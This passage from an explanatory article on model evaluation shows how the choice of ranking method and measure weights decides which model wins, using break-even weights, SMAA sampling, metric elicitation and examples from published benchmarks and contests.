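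They tested whether each method's ranking agreed with the original measures, whether it predicted the ranking on a dataset left out of the calculation, and whether it stayed similar across datasets, after they removed a measure, and after they added random noise of 5% to 30% to the scores. The average of z-scores had the best overall balance across these tests on both tasks.

On the missing-item task, Borda's points held up well when a measure was removed but were the second most sensitive to noise. This sensitivity probably arises because a tiny change can swap two nearly equal models, and the swap counts as a full place. When used to predict the ranking on a new dataset, Borda's points had an average correlation of 0.47 with the actual rankings (95% interval 0.43 to 0.52), compared with 0.52 (0.47 to 0.58) for z-scores.

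One of the five tests is unreliable. For the missing-item task, Gul and Bhat report that each method's ranking has exactly the same correlation with all four measures, usually above 0.98. That can't be right, because the measures rank the models differently. DualE is first on one and tenth on another. The tests also reward stability and agreement, and a method can have both without choosing the model that best serves a user.

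### How the mean rank can reject the true model

Proper scores favour the true probabilities only on average, and converting scores to ranks can remove that guarantee. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, using outcomes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One model has the correct distribution and the other assumes a standard deviation of 0.85. Each model forecasts the 99th percentile, which is 2.33 for the true model and 1.98 for the narrow one. The score penalises an outcome above the forecast 99 times as heavily as one the same distance below.

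They simulated 100,000 test sets of each length and ranked the two models on every set.

| Outcomes per test set | Mean rank of true model | Mean rank of narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| 28 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.37 | 1.63 |

The true model has the better average score in every row, 0.05 against 0.06, but the narrow model has the better mean rank in the first two. When a test set has only four outcomes, there is a 91% chance that all of them fall below 1.98. The narrow model's forecast is then closer to every outcome, so it ranks first on that test set by a small margin. In the remaining sets it can lose by a large margin, but it drops only one place however large the margin is. Adding more test sets of the same length wouldn't help, because it would only make the narrow model more certain to have the better mean rank.

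Corani and colleagues found the same conflict in real sales data. They compared two standard models of demand, the Poisson and the negative binomial, which allows for more frequent spikes, on 30,490 series of daily sales from a forecasting competition. On forecasts of the 99.5th percentile, the Poisson had the better mean rank for every test length up to the full 28 days, while the negative binomial had the better average score. Nobody knows the true model for these data, but the negative binomial's mean rank improved as the tests got longer, and earlier research also favours it.

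They recommend the mean scaled score. To compute it, the analyst divides each model's score on a series by a number that reflects the size of the series, such as its average past value, and then averages the results over all the series. They advise trying at least two such numbers, though the three they tried all led to the same choices. This advice applies when the analyst has one measure and many datasets, so the hospital can't use it to combine AUROC with running time.

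### When to use ranks

Ranks are most useful when differences in score have no clear meaning, as with experts' ratings of how easy a model is to interpret. They also limit the effect of a single extreme result. In Gul and Bhat's data, one measure is the average position of the correct answer in a model's list of guesses. On one dataset, the model ComplEx has an average position of 3,623, while the other 19 models range from 156 to 808. This figure would dominate an average of ComplEx's raw positions, but in a ranking it counts only as last place. Limiting its effect is an advantage if the figure comes from a faulty experiment, but a serious drawback if ComplEx really does fail that badly.

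An analyst can report the size of differences alongside the ranks. Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMHC*, do this for models that predict health from wearable devices. They give each model's average rank and a skill score based on its errors relative to those of a reference model:

Skill score = 1 − geometric mean of (model's error / reference model's error)

A score of 0.2 means errors are typically 20% smaller than the reference model's. Halving the error on one task and doubling it on another gives a score of zero. Corani and colleagues warn that ratios like these can also favour the wrong model when test sets are short. In their simulation with four outcomes per set, the narrow model's relative error was 0.93, which would make it look 7% better than the true one.

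## Finding out how far the weights decide the winner

A weighted score depends on the weights, and so does a merged ranking, even one that gives every measure one vote. An analyst can find out how much they matter by changing the weights and recomputing the winner. Suppose three models have the following results, all on fixed scales from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | Utility |
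|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Each model wins under one of these three sets of weights:

| Weights on accuracy, calibration and utility | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.733 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.760 | 0.700 | 0.740 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.600 | 0.780 | 0.720 |

### Break-even weights

A break-even weight is the weight at which two models tie. Let w be the weight on accuracy, and let the other two measures share the rest equally. Then

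Score of P = 0.90w + (0.50 + 0.60)(1 − w)/2 = 0.55 + 0.35w

Score of R = 0.75w + (0.70 + 0.75)(1 − w)/2 = 0.725 + 0.025w

These are equal when w = 0.175/0.325, or about 0.54. Q scores 0.70 whatever w is, so it never wins here. The user therefore only has to decide whether accuracy deserves more than about 54% of the weight. The same calculation for each measure shows how far its weight can move from one third before R loses.

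| Measure | R stays first while its weight is | Winner beyond that point |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | below 54% | P |
| Calibration | below 43% | Q |
| Utility | above 23% | Q |

A common shortcut is to change one weight by a fixed percentage and rescale the others in proportion. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) changed each weight by 30% in both directions and found the same ranking every time. The percentage is arbitrary, though. In the example, raising the weight on calibration by 30% takes it to 43.3%, just past the break-even point, so Q wins, but raising it by 25% would have left R first.

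Changing one weight at a time can also miss combined effects. R stays first if either accuracy or calibration has a weight of 40% and the other two measures share the rest equally. But if both have 40% and utility has 20%, Q wins by 0.74 to 0.73.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for AI agents that handle industrial maintenance, in which a small difference in weights decided the outcome. The organisers gave planning 40% of the final score and execution 60%.

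| Team | Planning | Execution | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Maintenance Crew | 56.53 | 57.32 | 57.00 |
| WaterLevel | 60.05 | 54.59 | 56.78 |

WaterLevel was 3.52 points ahead on planning and 2.73 behind on execution, so the break-even weight on execution is 3.52/(3.52 + 2.73), or 56%. With equal weights, WaterLevel would have won.

One more success or failure on a hidden planning task could also have changed the winner, whatever the weights, because each task was worth 1.1 points of the final score, nearly five times the winning margin.

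### Mapping the weights

With three measures, every possible set of weights is a point in a triangle, and straight lines divide the triangle into regions where each model wins. If a is the weight on accuracy and k the weight on calibration,

P beats R when a > 1/2 + k/6

Q beats R when k > (5 − 4a)/9

P beats Q when k < (1 + a)/5

The lines meet at weights of about 55%, 31% and 14%, where all three models tie. R's region covers 46% of the triangle, Q's covers 34% and P's covers 20%.

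A user who can give only ranges for the weights can check whether R wins at every corner of the area those ranges allow. If it does, it also wins everywhere inside, because the boundaries are straight. Suppose accuracy gets between 25% and 45% of the weight, calibration gets between 15% and 35%, and utility gets the rest. R wins at all four corners, so the user doesn't need to narrow the ranges.

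Patel and colleagues tested how the winner of their contest changed as they varied both the weight on execution and the scale of a measure called t-match. The organisers had meant t-match to supply 10% of each track's score, but they left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points. Putting it on the same scale would have made WaterLevel the winner. The official winner came first in 44% of the 80 combinations of the two settings. That percentage depends on which combinations were included, but the break-even weight and the scaling error alone show that the result was not secure.

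### Sampling the weights

With more than three measures there is no simple map to draw, so analysts sample the weights instead. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, introduced the standard method, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis:

1. Draw a set of weights at random.
2. Score and rank the models with those weights.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count how often each model takes each rank.
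5. For each model, average the weights from the draws in which it came first.

The averages from step 5 are the model's central weights, which describe the typical user who should choose that model. The exact results for P, Q and R are below (some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding).

| Model | First | Second | Last | Central weights on accuracy, calibration and utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
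| P | 20% | 28% | 52% | 70%, 13%, 17% |
| Q | 34% | 21% | 45% | 24%, 60%, 15% |
| R | 46% | 51% | 3% | 24%, 23%, 53% |

The original method counted only first places. *SMAA-2*, Lahdelma and Salminen's 2001 extension, added counts of the other ranks because first places alone can favour extreme options over good compromises. In this example, R has the most first places and is also rarely last. Analysts can also count how often one model beats another, which *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) calls the pairwise winning index. R beats P under 79% of the weights and beats Q under 64%.

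The method can allow for sampling noise by drawing the models' scores at random as well as the weights. A model's confidence factor is the chance that it comes first when the weights are fixed at its own central weights and the scores are drawn at random. If every score in the example had an independent standard error of 0.05, P would beat R about 85% of the time at P's central weights, so P's confidence factor would be at most about 85%.

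### Why the shares are not probabilities of being best

R's 46% is a probability of being best only if the right weights are equally likely to be anywhere in the triangle. *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, a guide from IMI PROTECT, a European project on the benefits and risks of medicines, describes such results as simple to interpret when read as ranked probabilities. But few users are that uncertain about the weights, and a little information about their preferences can change the shares completely.

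| What the user knows | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| Accuracy has the largest weight | 60% | 15% | 24% |
| Calibration has the largest weight | 0% | 86% | 14% |
| Utility has the largest weight | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The way the analyst draws the weights also affects the result, just as the distribution of cost ratios could decide between tests S and T. To spread the weights evenly, the analyst can cut a line of length 1 at two random points and use the lengths of the three pieces. Drawing three random numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their sum produces too many sets of weights close to equal, which raises R's share to 59% and lowers P's to 11%.

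Even a user who really is that uncertain shouldn't choose by the share of first places, because a model could win most draws narrowly and lose the rest badly. The average score accounts for the size of those wins and losses, and it is easy to compute. The score is linear in the weights, so a model's average over all the draws equals its score at the average weights. When the weights are spread evenly over the triangle, the average gives each measure equal weight, and R leads with 0.733.

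A cautious user might also ask how far each model could fall short of the best one. The shortfall is always largest when one measure has all the weight, reaching 0.20 for R, 0.25 for Q and 0.40 for P.

### Leaving out one measure

A simpler check is to drop each measure in turn and recompute the winner. With equal weights on the remaining two measures, dropping accuracy leaves R first, dropping calibration makes P and R tie at 0.75, and dropping utility makes Q the winner. This check is especially useful when two measures overlap.

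*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 13 language models use financial data tools. It scores each model on nine measures, rescales the scores and averages them. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.788, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.750 and GPT-5.4 with 0.737.

Five of the nine omissions left the whole ranking unchanged, and each of the other four switched one pair of models. The top three were the same every time. Cao and colleagues also tried replacing the average with the median and reducing the hidden weight of the six measures that a language model had judged. Each of these changes switched only the models in eighth and ninth place.

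Break-even weights calculated from their results show how secure first place is. Opus leads on six of the nine measures, so it would stay first if any of those had more weight. The table shows how much weight each of the other three would need for Opus to lose first place, if the other eight measures shared the rest equally. Each measure actually has a weight of 11%.

| Measure | Weight at which Opus loses first place | New leader |
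|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 48% | GPT-5.4 |
| Step efficiency | 61% | GPT-5.4 |
| Absence of duplicate tool calls | 99% | Qwen-3.5-9B |

Second place is less secure. GPT-5.4 overtakes Sonnet if the three measures computed without a judge together get more than 54% of the weight, and Cao and colleagues tried shares only up to 50%. The two models also changed places when a different language model was the judge.

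### A leaderboard whose winner changed

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a much less stable result on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six test scores for each of 4,576 language models. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and compared each winner with the winner under equal weights. They then repeated this with wider and narrower spreads of weights.

| Spread of the random weights | Draws with a different winner |
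|---|---|
| Fairly close to equal | 12% |
| Somewhat wider | 19% |
| Even over all possible weights | 38% |
| Mostly concentrated on one or two tests | 63% |

With the even spread, 23 different models came first at least once. Dropping one test, MMLU-Pro, moved the leader to fourth place, even though another test ranked the models almost identically. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.95 (Kendall's measure, where 1 means no pair of models switched order). So a high correlation across thousands of models is weak evidence that the winner would stay first under different weights.

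The leaderboard's winner was a compromise that ranked only 441st on the mathematics test, whereas Opus led on most of FinTrace's measures. The leaderboard also had thousands of candidates, which made near-ties at the top more likely.

Weights matter even within a single measure. Ordinary accuracy, for example, gives every test question the same weight. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) reweighted the questions in several tests 100,000 times. On ANLI, a reasoning test, the top two models changed places in about half of the weightings. On a test of summarising news articles, any two models changed places less than 0.01% of the time.

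A model that ranks first under every set of weights may still lead only because of sampling noise. In a study of cervical cells, Albzour and Lam tried 5,000 random sets of weights, and Swin-Tiny was the best single network in about 93.7% of them. They recommended averaging its predictions with those of TinyViT-5M, and these two networks were the top pair in 96.8% of the sets. But the pair's improvement over Swin-Tiny alone was not statistically significant on any of the eight measures.

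### Asking people for weights

Sensitivity checks show which weights would change the winner, but someone still has to decide which weights are right. One way is swing weighting, in which the user gives each measure points for how much its improvement from worst to best matters. If the measures are on fixed scales, the analyst then has to divide each measure's points by the size of that improvement.

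Suppose a user considers the improvements in accuracy and calibration equally valuable, at 100 points each, and gives utility 50.

| Measure | Improvement | Points | Points per unit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 to 0.90 | 100 | 500 | 53% |
| Calibration | 0.50 to 0.90 | 100 | 250 | 26% |
| Utility | 0.50 to 0.75 | 50 | 200 | 21% |

R wins with these weights. An analyst who forgot the division would use 40%, 40% and 20%, and would choose Q.

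The analyst can also estimate the same weights with trade-off questions, which compare two measures at a time. The analyst describes two imaginary models that differ only on those measures, then adjusts one until the user finds them equally good. If a gain of 0.05 in utility just makes up for a loss of 0.10 in accuracy, utility should have twice the weight of accuracy. Two such answers are enough for three measures, and the analyst can use a third to check whether the first two are consistent.

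*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) criticises swing weighting for asking about unnatural cases, in which every measure but one is at its worst. It uses a more general method that lets an expert judge more realistic combinations and answer with ranges. This produces a set of acceptable weights, and the analyst can check each corner of this set.

When the measures are counts of errors, practitioners can state a decision threshold instead of an abstract weight, as the clinicians did for ADNEX. This may be easier for a doctor who already uses a threshold at work.

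### Inferring weights from choices

People who can't state a weight may still be able to say which of two models they prefer. Hiranandani and colleagues turned this into a procedure called metric elicitation in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018). It assumes that the user judges a yes-or-no model by

Score = c × TN/N + (1 − c) × TP/N

where c is the user's unknown cost ratio. Since c is also the best decision threshold for a calibrated model, the analyst can find it by a search:

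1. Start with the range of thresholds from 0 to 1.
2. Take five equally spaced thresholds across the range, including both ends, and work out the errors the model makes at each.
3. Show the user the results for neighbouring thresholds, two at a time, and ask which are better.
4. Keep the half of the range around the preferred threshold.
5. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, and use its midpoint as c.

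Each round takes four comparisons and halves the range, so 20 comparisons narrow it to about 3 percentage points.

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022), Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues tried the procedure on ten people, who chose between systems for diagnosing cancer.

| Inferred cost ratio | People | How much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 | 31 times |
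| 12.5% to 14% | 6 | 6 to 7 times |
| 33% to 36% | 2 | About twice |

These differences are large enough to change which model is chosen. At a prevalence of 20%, eight of the ten would prefer the sensitive test S and two would prefer the specific test T.

### How consistent the answers are

Ali and colleagues then asked each person to choose between 15 more pairs of systems. The inferred score predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices, and 91% on average. All ten people knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. This supports asking people for choices instead of numbers.

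The 91% is less impressive than it looks. According to Hiranandani's thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), the extra pairs were random points around a common centre. In half of such pairs, one system has more true positives and more true negatives, so anyone should prefer it. Plain accuracy would therefore agree on about 80% of the pairs with a person whose cost ratio is 12.5%. A harder test would use only pairs that involve a trade-off. Participants were also not asked to repeat the exercise on another day, and none reported more than "some" knowledge of healthcare.

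The wording of the questions can also affect the weights. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) lists a 1988 experiment in which Weber and colleagues asked 256 business students to evaluate future jobs. The students gave an objective more total weight when the questionnaire split it into parts. An analyst who asks separately about accuracy, the F1 score and AUROC may therefore give discrimination more weight than the user would give it as a single item.

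An analyst can allow for inconsistent answers by asking some questions twice in different forms and using the gap between the answers as a range for the weight. If the same model wins throughout that range, the inconsistency doesn't affect the choice.

### Groups that disagree

People may choose conflicting weights because the errors affect them differently. A missed cancer harms the patient, a false alarm harms the patient and takes up staff time, and the hospital pays for both. No calculation can settle how much say each group should have. Developers know the measures well, but they are usually poor substitutes for these groups because the errors don't affect them.

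Suppose three hospital departments must share one model. Each gives 60% of the weight to a different measure and 20% to each of the other two.

| Department's main concern | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Calibration | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Utility | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.733 |

Each department has a different favourite, but R is the first choice of one and the second choice of the other two. It also has the best average. If each department used its own favourite, the average would be 0.76, so sharing R lowers the average by 0.027. The hospital can compare that loss with the expense of running three models.

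Averaging treats a gain of 0.01 as equally valuable to every department. It can also hide a serious loss to one group, so the hospital should look at each row as well as the average. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) combines participants' swing weights with a geometric mean, so a measure gets no weight if any participant gives it zero.

Often the group doesn't need to agree on the weights. *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020) proposes ways to measure how much a group would gain by settling a disputed judgement. The break-even weights give a rough measure of this. If calibration and utility get equal weight, members who would put anywhere from 30% to 50% of the weight on accuracy don't need to settle their disagreement, because R wins throughout that range.

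### Fixing the weights in advance

Anyone who chooses weights after seeing the results can make P, Q or R win and find a plausible reason for it. They may do this sincerely, since someone who already prefers P may come to think that accuracy matters most. Trying several sets of weights and reporting only one also makes it more likely that sampling noise will produce the desired winner. The analyst should therefore write down the measures, scales, formula and weights before scoring the models.

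Swing weights are harder to fix in advance if the questions refer to the worst and best candidates, because the analyst doesn't yet know their scores. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* avoids this problem by asking about the improvement from a neutral level to a good one. For a prediction model, the hospital could define both levels before testing begins.

Weights fixed in advance can still be wrong. The contest organisers published a formula for combining scores, but a scaling error in it made t-match almost irrelevant. Bisht and Agarwal fixed weights on genes in their first comparison, but those weights were a poor substitute for the contest's own. When an analyst finds such a mistake, the best remedy is to report the results under both the original and the corrected weights and explain the change.

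### What to report

A reader who disagrees with the weights should be able to replace them. For that, the analyst needs to publish:

- every model's separate score on every measure, unrounded, with an interval;
- the direction of each measure, the values that correspond to 0 and 1 on its scale, and the formula that combines the measures;
- the weights, with who chose them, how and when;
- the break-even weights closest to the ones used, and the model that wins beyond them;
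- where privacy allows, each model's predictions and the outcomes, so that others can compare the models case by case or add a measure.

*StoreBench* (2026) tests AI agents that run online shops. Its main score gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. The paper also reports the average for each component and recomputes the ranking under two other sets of weights. The top four models stay in the same order under all three sets, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol change places.

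| Weights on business, reliability and continuity | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.552 | 0.538 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.608 | 0.619 |

If continuity stays at 10%, Gemini's lead falls steadily from 0.014 to −0.011 between these rows, so the two models tie when business results have a weight of about 59%. *StoreBench* also reports how often each model passes a minimum score, but the minimums were set for the original weights. Recomputing the pass rates for other weights would require the scores from each run, not just the averages, and a rule for setting new minimums.

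Sometimes the results don't support naming a single winner. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) ranks language models on how well they adapt their expressions of certainty to instructions. It found the same top four under every combined score it tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights, and those models' intervals overlapped heavily. It therefore reports the leading group without claiming that any one model is best.
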